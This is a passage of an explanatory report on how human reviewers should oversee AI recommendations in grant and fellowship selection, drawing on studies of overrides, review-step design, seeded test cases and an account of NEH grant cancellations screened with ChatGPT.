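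On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, which the average alone would not show. An organisation that removed all discretion would lose the benefit of people like these.

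De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found more encouraging behaviour at a child-maltreatment hotline, where screeners decide which reports to investigate. A software fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong risk score. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a follow-up using the same fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the screeners' decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments overall, so the screeners had started to use the tool without following it blindly. This shows that people can correct errors selectively, which a high *c* and a low *w* require. But resisting some wrong scores doesn't establish that the screeners' overrides improved decisions overall.

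### How people and AI perform together

Researchers can compare people assisted by AI with people working alone, or with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. The two comparisons have consistently given different results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. On average, people assisted by AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

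In October 2026, the same researchers repeated their review for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Newer AI systems have therefore not closed this gap. Results varied a great deal between experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked this work on only 30 papers at each stage.

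Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. That seems to conflict with the MIT Solve experiment, where showing rationales with the AI's verdict had no added effect. But the analysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result. The same caveat applies to the finding that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

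A foundation that relies on overworked human screeners could reasonably treat the first comparison as a reason to give them AI help. The second comparison matters more when an AI system already makes good recommendations and the foundation must decide what a human check would add.

#### Fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested five ways of dividing work between people and an AI. They paid members of the public to classify statements based on Wikipedia as true or false, with web searches allowed. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. A first round with 1,501 people measured participants' accuracy at each level of AI confidence, and a second round with new participants tested the five arrangements.

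| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI help | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI estimate shown | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, without the estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, with the estimate shown | 74.9% |

The fifth arrangement, which is not in the table, replaced the exact estimates with three levels, similar to red, amber and green. People who saw these levels did about as well as those who saw the full range (72.5%).

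AI help made people more accurate, but giving them the final say on every statement produced about one more error per hundred than letting the AI decide alone. People improved on the AI where it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when its probability estimate was 50%. When the estimate was above 69% or below 33%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. The best arrangement therefore let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and people decide the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

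The team revised the paper in August 2026 to estimate how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly alone. If people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, letting them decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The best division of labour would still give them about 14% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. These are predictions, since nobody reran the experiment with the new model, but they are consistent with the formula, in which the same human habits do more harm as *e* falls.

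#### Radiologists

An AI tool made no difference on average to radiologists' accuracy in an experiment that Alex Moehring described in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. Over 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with the tool, which was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The tool helped when its predictions were confident, but when they were uncertain, the radiologists did worse than with no AI information.

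Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. A grant reviewer could easily make the second mistake. If a proposal's fluent writing raises both her rating and the AI system's, their agreement is weak evidence that the science is good.

According to the radiology study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), it is best to assign each case to either a person or the AI, and only rarely to a person with AI help, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes. The result for fact-checkers was similar, but for partly different reasons. They gave roughly the right weight to the AI and far too much to their own judgement. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7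 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI.

In both experiments, people relied too little on AI, whereas in many experiments on automation bias they relied too much. The findings are compatible, because the same person can accept a persuasive wrong verdict and reject a correct one. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, moves *c* and *w* in the same direction, so accuracy improves reliably only if reviewers get better at recognizing which recommendations are wrong.

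### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The clearest reason to override an AI system is that the reviewer has relevant information the system lacks. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a child welfare hotline's tool miscalculated details of families' earlier contact with child welfare services, while screeners could look up the correct history in their own data systems. Similarly, a grant reviewer may know that a proposal's "missing" ethics approval is in an appendix the software failed to open. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers some mathematical support for limiting overrides to cases like these. It shows that, without further assumptions, any fixed rule for combining two predictions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate predictor, unless the rule always defers to the same one. The paper suggests that collaboration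 could still work if one predictor stepped in only to correct the other's obvious errors, but being very confident that something is an error doesn't make it an obvious one.

Extra information can also make decisions worse. The good and bad judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the bad ones to demographic factors such as race. These are the judges' own accounts, but they suggest prejudice may explain part of the difference. In a selection, a sense that a candidate "isn't quite a fellow" may be private information that makes the decision worse.

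Inconsistency also helped explain why some judges did worse than others. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the information available to both the judge and the original algorithm. It reproduced the judge's habits but left out variation that this information couldn't explain. The better judges outperformed the algorithms that imitated them, so what they added was useful. The worse judges did less well than their imitations, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise. For example, after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. A panel that has just learned of a failed project might similarly turn against the next proposal that resembles it.

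Reviewers are more likely to notice such habits if they find out how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad exception. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms give managers more feedback on the quality of their hires. Grant reviewers have less chance still to learn from their decisions, since even a funded project may take years to produce results. Feedback may not work quickly, however. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after each statement and were still overconfident, although they had only 30 or 40 statements to learn from.

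Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed and the judges returned to normal soon after the vote. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommendations to be lenient made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for a decision, as well as what they know. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice is partly shielded from blame if the release goes wrong.

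### Whether merit has a right answer

All these calculations assume that somebody can tell when a decision is wrong. A defendant either turns up in court or doesn't, but there is no such test of whether a proposal deserved a grant. Two experts can read the same proposal, agree on every fact and still disagree because one values originality and the other a reliable plan. If merit depends partly on what a programme ought to value, an AI system's "error rate" depends on whose values the funder chooses as the standard.

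A model trained to predict past peer-review scores will look accurate by that measure even if the scores undervalued unusual work, and a reviewer who overrides the model to support such work will appear to be making mistakes. This is a serious objection to claims that AI judges merit better than a panel. The discarded "la Caixa" winner had mixed peer reviews but convinced an interview panel, so an override in its favour would have been doubtful by the peer reviews but right by the panel's decision. Angelova and colleagues could measure judges' skill because the law gave the judges a single objective. They note that this is much harder where decision-makers may pursue several aims, as in college admissions.

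Even factual tasks can have unreliable answer keys. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with their database and found the database wrong or ambiguous in 12. An unreliable standard can badly distort an estimate of *e*. Suppose an AI system is wrong about 10% of proposals, and the panel used to check it is also wrong about 10%, independently. They will disagree on about 18% of proposals, and the AI will be right in half of those cases.

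Still, many selection errors are mistakes regardless of anyone's values. An AI system may read the wrong date from a CV, overlook a budget line or criticise a proposal for lacking a control group that the proposal describes. A funder can count these errors without deciding how to define merit.

A funder can state the standard it uses to judge overrides and test whether its conclusion holds under another. Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers were accepting shorter service in exchange for more productive workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people. Angelova and colleagues got similar results whether they counted missed court dates, new arrests or only violent ones. A grant programme could compare overrides with a fresh panel's scores, with interview results and, much later, with what the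 projects achieved. If overrides looked poor on all of these, the reviewers would have difficulty blaming the choice of standard. If the results conflicted, the funder would have to decide what it wanted its reviewers to look for.

Research by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, found that human reviewers provide information about the quality of scientific proposals that CVs and other quantitative metrics do not. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that their own results may not apply to more skilled work, where a manager's private knowledge could be worth more. Neither point shows that reviewers add as much to a current language model that has read the whole proposal, and a new comparison would be needed to find out.

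### Leaving routine decisions to AI

The evidence supports letting AI handle some decisions alone. When a rule is clear and the system rarely misapplies it, reviewers have few errors to fix and many chances to overturn a correct result by mistake. Checking also takes time they could spend on difficult cases. Decisions to let an application continue are the best suited to automation, because mistakes can still be caught at a later stage.

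Automatic rejection is harder to justify, even if the system is very confident. Agarwal and colleagues knew how far to trust the AI's confidence because they had labels for about 42,000 statements. A funder has comparable information only for proposals it has fully assessed, and a model that is well calibrated on ordinary proposals may be confidently wrong about unusual ones. Before automating rejections, a funder would need an audit sample large enough to estimate how many good applications it would reject.

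Accuracy is also only one reason to have a person decide. Applicants may have a legal right to human involvement, or want somebody to be responsible for refusing them. A funder could reasonably accept 10.5 errors per hundred instead of 10 if it means a person has considered the decision and can defend it.

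## Designing the review step

A funder can influence how many AI errors its reviewers correct, and how many correct recommendations they reverse, through the order in which it shows them information, the questions on the form, the time it allows and how it checks their work. There is little direct evidence from grants or fellowships on most of these choices, so a funder also needs a way to find out whether its own review step works.

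### Judging the application first

The review software can collect a reviewer's provisional verdict before showing her the AI recommendation, so that the AI's score cannot anchor her initial judgment. She can then change her verdict after seeing the recommendation.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by Baum and Laux that helps to explain why the order matters. It distinguishes arrangements in which the person and the AI system form independent judgements from those in which the system's output has become part of how the person sees the case. To assess a system, an overseer needs some judgement that does not come from it. A reviewer who sees an AI summary and a score of 3 before reading the proposal has already lost part of that independence.

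The nursing experiment offers indirect support. According to AI Frontiers, the AI system struggled with some routine cases that nurses handled easily alone, yet nurses who saw its misleading predictions got those cases wrong, despite knowing enough to get them right. But the researchers did not test whether rating the patients first would have helped. Committing to a verdict first may also lead reviewers to defend it against good advice, and those who know that the AI's answer is coming may enter anything to get past the first screen.

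Recording reviewers' verdicts both before and after they see the AI system's recommendation also lets the funder measure the system's influence. Suppose reviewers change 120 verdicts after seeing the recommendation, 100 of them from "advance" to "reject". The funder then knows that the system mostly makes reviewers harsher, and can send those 100 applications to someone else. If reviewers see the recommendation from the start, nobody can tell which verdicts it changed.

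The main drawback is the extra reading time. The "la Caixa" Foundation refused to hide its flags because reviewers would have had to assess each flagged proposal in full. With this order, the AI system checks the reviewer's work but does not shorten it.

Syracuse University has chosen the opposite order. Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions* reports that generative AI will "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts, convert their grades to a common scale and attach a short summary. Admissions staff still review every application and can ask the AI questions about it. Converting grades is mostly factual, and automating it gives readers more time for everything else. The summary is riskier because it directs a reader's attention before she has seen the application. A university could show the converted grades at the start, each linked to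 its line in the transcript, and hold back the summary until the reader has recorded her own view.

The order in which reviewers read applications also matters. The hiring managers in the ICO's study paid least attention to the candidates with the lowest scores. Giving reviewers applications in random order takes almost no effort and stops the AI ranking from determining which applicants get a tired reader.

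These precautions depend on reviewers not consulting an AI system of their own. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, examined 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that the company classified about 21% as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Detectors make mistakes, but even if the true figures were much lower, hiding the official recommendation would not guarantee that reviewers reach their first verdict unaided.

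### AI as a second reader

Virginia Tech, a large public university, uses AI to check a human reader's score. Applicants write four short essays, and two people used to score each one. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI system now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Admissions staff make all the final decisions.

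This arrangement protects applicants against a lapse by a single reader, such as a misread paragraph or a harsh mood late in the day, but only if the AI system does not make the same mistake. Suppose the person and the AI system each give a yes-or-no verdict, and each is wrong on 10% of applications. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of applications and are both wrong on 1%. If the AI system also makes half of the person's errors, they disagree on only 10% but are both wrong on 5%. The process then needs fewer extra readings, but five times as many errors go unnoticed.

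According to Fortune (2025), Virginia Tech's researchers trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. The model and the human readers are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both may undervalue an unusual essay if they have learned the university's usual idea of a good one.

Under the old system, a third person read an essay only when two human scores differed by more than four points. The new two-point threshold is not necessarily stricter, because models trained to predict scores often avoid the extremes, and the AI system may seldom differ by more than two points from a reader who also stays near the middle. It would help to know how many essays go to a second person and how often that person sides with the AI system, but Virginia Tech reports neither. It also does not say whether the first reader can see the AI score. A reader who sees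 it can avoid a second reading by moving her own score by a point.

Fortune reports that the university has 200 readers, who take about two minutes per essay, and that it expects to save 8,000 hours. That is plausible, since reading four essays from each of 57,622 applicants once would take about 7,700 hours. If disagreements sent one essay in five to a second person, the saving would fall from about 7,700 hours to about 6,100.

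An off-the-shelf model may be a poor second reader. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Llama models grade essays without training them for the task. The models' scores agreed only weakly with human grades and tended to be too high for short or underdeveloped essays. If a model scored applications this way, it would often disagree with a reader who rightly rejected a thin one, prompting an unnecessary second reading, and would fail to flag one that a reader had wrongly passed.

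An AI second reader can also become less useful as applicants change. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to score the writing quality of application essays, then stopped. CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) quotes a university spokesperson, via the student newspaper, who attributed the decision to applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools. When most essays are fluent, a fluency score cannot distinguish between them. A funder that uses an AI second reader should therefore compare the AI's scores with new human scores in every funding call.

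The person who resolves a disagreement should not see either earlier score, so that she reads the application instead of choosing between two opinions. A funder can also save time by sending her only the disagreements that could change the outcome. At screening, these are the applications with one score on each side of the cut-off, even if the scores are only a point apart. A three-point gap between two high scores may not matter at that stage.

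### Comments without a verdict

An AI system can also comment on the reviewer's work and leave her to judge the application. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach at ICLR 2025, covering 44,831 reviews. Reviewing a conference paper is much like reviewing a research proposal, except that authors at ICLR can reply to reviewers and revise their papers.

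About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent comments on it that only she and the conference chairs could see. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had the text of the paper and the review but not the reviewer's scores, and the team did not design it to suggest new criticisms. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for one version, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about a newer one.

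The system used five language models built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted comments, and the others merged, checked and formatted them. The comments had to pass four automated tests before the reviewer saw them. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because it leaves out the reviews that the system classified as needing no comments. Even if nobody updated any of those, the rate for all reviews in the feedback group would be 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate. Two AI researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen those 100 from reviews whose writers adopted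 most of the suggestions.

The reviewers' scores hardly moved, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring for a funder worried about automation bias, because the comments changed how reviewers explained their verdicts but had no noticeable effect on the verdicts.

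The trial did not measure whether the conference made better decisions, though, and the preferred reviews were not necessarily more correct. Making a wrong criticism more specific can make it more persuasive. The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because the team required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Nearly half of its comments asked reviewers to clarify a concern about methods. To prevent false rejections, a funder would want more comments such as "you write that there is no control group, but page 9 describes one". Current models are much better at finding such passages, but the funder would need to check how often they find the wrong one.

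AI help can influence reviewers even when it leaves out the verdict. Some of the nurses saw only AI annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's record, without a prediction. AI Frontiers reports that these annotations had a similar but weaker effect, helping nurses when the AI system was right and misleading them when it was wrong. Comments on a finished review probably have less influence than highlights on an unread file, although neither study compared the two.

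The California Institute of Technology uses AI to gather evidence about applicants. CNN reports that the system reads applicants' scientific research and asks them questions, and faculty members later view the exchange. This gives the faculty more information about each applicant, but they still have to form their own opinion of it.

Some funders, including the ERC, do not allow their reviewers this kind of help. Those reviewers can write their own critique but have to rely on colleagues to catch a misreading.

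### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

If reviewers have to give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is quicker. The UK Home Office reportedly required officials to explain why they rejected a tool's recommendation in an immigration case, but not why they accepted one. An official who is unsure and still has a long list to finish can save time by agreeing. Sterz and colleagues raised the same concern about overseers who must file a report after each override.

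Asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI removes that advantage. This adds the most work where reviewers usually agree, which is also where the funder has the least evidence that anyone read the file. If each reason takes a minute to write, 2,000 reasons take about 33 hours.

A reviewer can easily satisfy an equal rule without thinking by copying the AI system's rationale, much as the specialists in causal inference repeated their AI agent's arguments. A funder can make copying harder by asking for a provisional verdict and the reason for it before showing any AI text, and by requiring the reviewer to point to something in the application. "Weak methodology" could describe hundreds of proposals, but a manager can check a specific reason such as "The plan on page 6 is to recruit 20 patients, but the analysis on page 8 needs 200" in under a minute.

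A funder could require a second reason only from reviewers who change their verdict after seeing the AI output, and ask them to name what in the application changed their mind. This makes it harder to drift towards the AI system's view, but it also discourages useful corrections. A funder that mainly fears false rejections could require the second reason only for changes from "advance" to "reject". There is no good evidence yet on how much any of these rules improves decisions, so a funder might try two versions of the form on randomly chosen applications.

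### Time for each application

If four reviewers share 2,000 applications and each works six hours a day for ten days, they have 240 hours in total, or 7.2 minutes per application. Each reviewer has to screen 50 applications a day. Reading a 1,500-word statement takes about six minutes, which leaves little more than a minute for the CV, the AI output, the verdict and the reason. If two reviewers read every application, each has 3.6 minutes for it.

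Careful human review takes much longer than this in some places. Blaire Moody Rideout, director of undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan's business school, puts it at half an hour per application in Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. Her applicants also submit a portfolio, so a simple fellowship form would probably take less time. At her rate, 2,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, and the four reviewers would get through only 480. The university as a whole spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers who help with essays, or about $4 for each of its more than 115,000 applications.

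Very short checks also frustrate reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

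Concentrating on borderline cases makes sense for catching the most errors in a limited time, but a fellowship programme that did only this would leave the other applicants without a human decision under the ICO's draft guidance. If the programme promises everyone a human decision, it has to divide its reviewers' available time by the number of applications it expects before it opens the call. If that leaves too few minutes for each application, it can shorten the form, limit applications, hire more reviewers, or admit that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards for them.

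### Training and expertise

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, describes finding errors as dependent on how detectable they are and how well the overseer can identify them. Training can help with both if it covers the particular tool. A funder could show reviewers ten past applications that its AI system misjudged, explain what the system overlooked in each, and let them practise on ten more.

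A funder would do better to choose reviewers for this work by how they perform on test cases than by their subject expertise. In the MIT Solve experiment, AI rejections swayed both experts and non-experts. An article in AI Frontiers says that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake.

A reviewer who reads 500 applications one at a time would hardly notice if the AI system marked applicants from one region slightly lower than the rest. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which somebody monitors the system over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. In a fellowship call, a programme officer could look at the totals each evening while the reviewers concentrate on individual applications.

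### Why vigilance is expensive

Checking an AI system can be dull. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week the tutors reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its answers. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then added a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors, which created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their feedback made a difference, with some reason, since it led to only one update of the assistant.

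The study included only eight people on one course and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. But it suggests that telling reviewers what happened to the applications they saved from rejection could be an easy way to improve selections.

Reviewers get more bored as AI systems become more reliable. Bastani and Cachon argue, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that when errors are rare, reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. An organisation might then rationally rely on the AI system alone, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps reviewers engaged. The summary contains no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the cost can rise.

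Suppose a careful check takes 7.2 minutes, the reviewer values her time at £30 an hour, and she catches 70% of errors when she looks for them. The time she spends on each check is then worth £3.60 to her. If her only reward is a payment for each error she finds, and the AI system is wrong on 10% of applications, she finds one error in about every 14 checks. The payment has to be at least about £51 to make careful checking worthwhile for her. If the system is wrong on only 2%, she finds one error in about every 71 checks, and the payment has to be at least about £257.

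Few programmes would pay a bounty on overrides, because it encourages unnecessary ones. Paying per application is no better, because it rewards skimming. Paying for time, with an expected number of minutes for each application, at least removes the reward for speed. Tying pay to the winners' later performance would take years and could make reviewers less curious about the AI system's reasons, as bonuses did in Chan's loan experiment. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends rewarding oversight explicitly and having people judge when to trust the AI system, which is easier when its weaknesses are predictable.

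### Seeded cases and joint testing

Seeded cases let a funder observe and reward reviewers' success in catching an AI tool's mistakes. To make one, the funder takes an old application that did well, changes the identifying details, and attaches an AI recommendation to reject it. The recommendation should contain a mistake the tool really makes, such as overlooking a publication. Reviewers know that the pile includes tests but not which applications they are, and the funder removes the tests before making any decisions.

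If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors planted as a test, her observed rate is 70%, but with so few cases her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). She could be missing more than half of the errors or only about one in eight. If she caught 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 60% and 79%, but few programmes can give each reviewer 100 tests. If four reviewers together caught 56 of 80, their average catch rate would be roughly 59% to 80%, although an average can hide one person who catches almost nothing.

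The tests should include correct recommendations too, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch all 20 errors. Eighty tests at 7.2 minutes each take 9.6 hours, or 4% of the 240 hours in the earlier example. The tests' main weakness is that designers can seed only the errors they think of. A reviewer who spots wrong dates may still miss an unusual idea that the AI system has undervalued.

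Seeding also lowers the payment needed to make careful checking worthwhile. If the AI system is wrong about 2% of real applications and one in 20 applications in the pile is a seeded error, the reviewer meets an error in about 6.9% of applications. In the earlier calculation, this reduces the payment from £257 to about £75. The programme has to keep seeding throughout the call, since attention may fall once reviewers realise the tests have stopped.

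Before a tool goes live, a funder can test reviewers and the AI system together. The researchers behind the nursing experiment call this Joint Activity Testing. They compare people's performance with and without the AI on cases it handles well, moderately and badly, and they report the results for each kind separately. They invented the method, so they have an interest in promoting it, and they admit that it is slow and expensive. But arithmetic supports reporting the results separately.

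Suppose an AI system judges 90 of 100 past applications correctly and the other ten incorrectly. Reviewers working alone get 80% of each group right. With the AI system's help, they get 90% of the first group right but only 30% of the second. Their total rises from 80 correct decisions to 84, so the tool looks useful on average, but their correct decisions on the ten applications the system misjudged fall from eight to three.

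Testing the software alone would not have revealed this. Syracuse tested its AI process on past applications with personal information removed, according to Higher Ed Dive. A test like that can't show how admissions readers will respond unless they take part in it.

### What an override rate can show

Managers often watch the override rate, because the software records it automatically. It combines the errors that reviewers correct with the correct recommendations that they reverse. If *e* is again the AI system's error rate, and *c* and *w* are the shares of its wrong and right recommendations that reviewers override:

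override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Very different processes can produce the same rate. The table gives three invented examples, each with 100 applications.

| | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations reversed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, attentive reviewers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewers | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 18 |
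| Accurate AI, erratic reviewers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2% | 4 |

A low override rate can mean either that the AI system is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive. Requiring a minimum override rate, such as 5%, would not resolve this ambiguity, because reviewers could meet it by reversing recommendations at random.

The override rate and the catch rate from seeded cases together put an upper limit on the AI system's error rate. Every error that reviewers catch leads to an override, so the error rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the catch rate. If reviewers override 2% of recommendations and catch 70% of errors, the AI system is wrong about no more than 2.9% of applications. If they catch only 10%, it could be wrong about as many as 20%. If the 70% comes from catching 14 of 20 seeded errors, the sample is so small that the limit lies somewhere between 2.3% and 4.3%. This method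 works only if real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones, so an audit sample should confirm the result.

Comparing reviewers' override rates also helps if they receive applications at random. If three reviewers each override about 30 of 500 AI recommendations and a fourth overrides five, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth may be inattentive, or the other three may be too quick to disagree, and all four reviewers' results on seeded cases can indicate which.

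### An illustration for a fellowship call

The following review step is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A fellowship programme has 2,000 applications, four reviewers and 240 hours, as in the earlier example. The programme limits the personal statement to 800 words and the CV to one page so that a reviewer can read both in five minutes.

Each application goes to one reviewer, in random order and without any AI output. She decides whether to advance it to the panel and writes one sentence of reasons that refers to a passage in the application. An AI system then points out only passages that seem to contradict her reasons, without giving a score or verdict. She can keep or change her decision, and the software saves both versions.

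A separate AI system also judges each application, but the reviewers never see its verdict. If that verdict differs from either version of the reviewer's decision, a second reviewer reads the application without knowing the earlier decisions. The application advances if either reviewer's final decision is to support it, so the AI system can trigger a second reading but cannot reject anyone.

Each reviewer also receives 20 past applications as tests. Ten were successful but now come with a misleading AI comment that points towards rejection, and the other ten have accurate comments. The programme also draws 60 applications at random from those that both the reviewer and the AI system rejected, and has a different reviewer assess each one.

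| Task | Applications | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, decision and reason | 2,000 | 5 | 167 |
| Reading the AI comments | 2,000 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Second reading after a disagreement | 300 | 7 | 35 |
| Audit sample | 60 | 7 | 7 |
| Seeded cases and other tests | 80 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Training and discussion | | | 7 |
| Total | | | 240 |

The budget has no spare hours. It allows for disagreement about 15% of applications, and every 100 additional applications that need a second reading would add almost 12 hours. The AI systems also save no reading time compared with having one person read each application. They find some of the applications that a single reader would have misjudged, but this takes about a fifth of the reviewing hours.

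The programme sends no rejections until it has counted the test results and the audit sample. Suppose the reviewers and the AI system have jointly rejected 1,500 applications, and the audit finds that three of the 60 sampled applications should have advanced. The best estimate is then 75 false rejections. Rereading all 1,500 at seven minutes each would take another 175 hours, so the programme needs to set aside money for that rereading before the call opens.

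## Who answers for the decision

Suppose a fellowship programme discovers in June that it wrongly rejected 75 people in March, and one of them asks who was responsible. A software company built the model that scored her work too low. A reviewer confirmed the rejection, the programme director signed the letter, and the trustees approved the purchase of the tool. Each contributed to the outcome and can blame someone else.

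Being responsible for a decision can mean causing it, having the authority to make it, being able to explain it, or bearing its consequences. A professor who reads an application and rejects it fills the first three roles herself and will probably receive any complaint. Using AI can divide these roles among people who never meet. In the fellowship programme, the model's low score may have caused the rejection. The director had authority over the decision but never saw the application, and the reviewer can explain only that the score was low. The applicant bears the consequences, losing the fellowship regardless of who was at fault.

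### The humanities grants case

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. The case concerns ending existing grants rather than choosing new ones, but it is unusually well documented because lawsuits brought out the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge in New York who decided those lawsuits.

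At NEH, peer reviewers, staff and a national council normally consider a grant application before the chairperson decides on it. The chairperson has followed the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time. A chairperson who agrees this often can still be exercising judgment, because the recommendations come from people who have assessed the applications, and the chairperson is free to reject them. NEH had rarely cancelled a grant once awarded. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple of cases in about twenty years, involving recipients who had broken the terms.

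#### How the grants were chosen

President Trump issued orders in early 2025 to end federal support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other things. NEH staff responded by rating grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to the subjects in the orders. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, took over the review. Neither had worked in grant-making or assessed humanities research.

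Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into lists that included "Craziest Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, with a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

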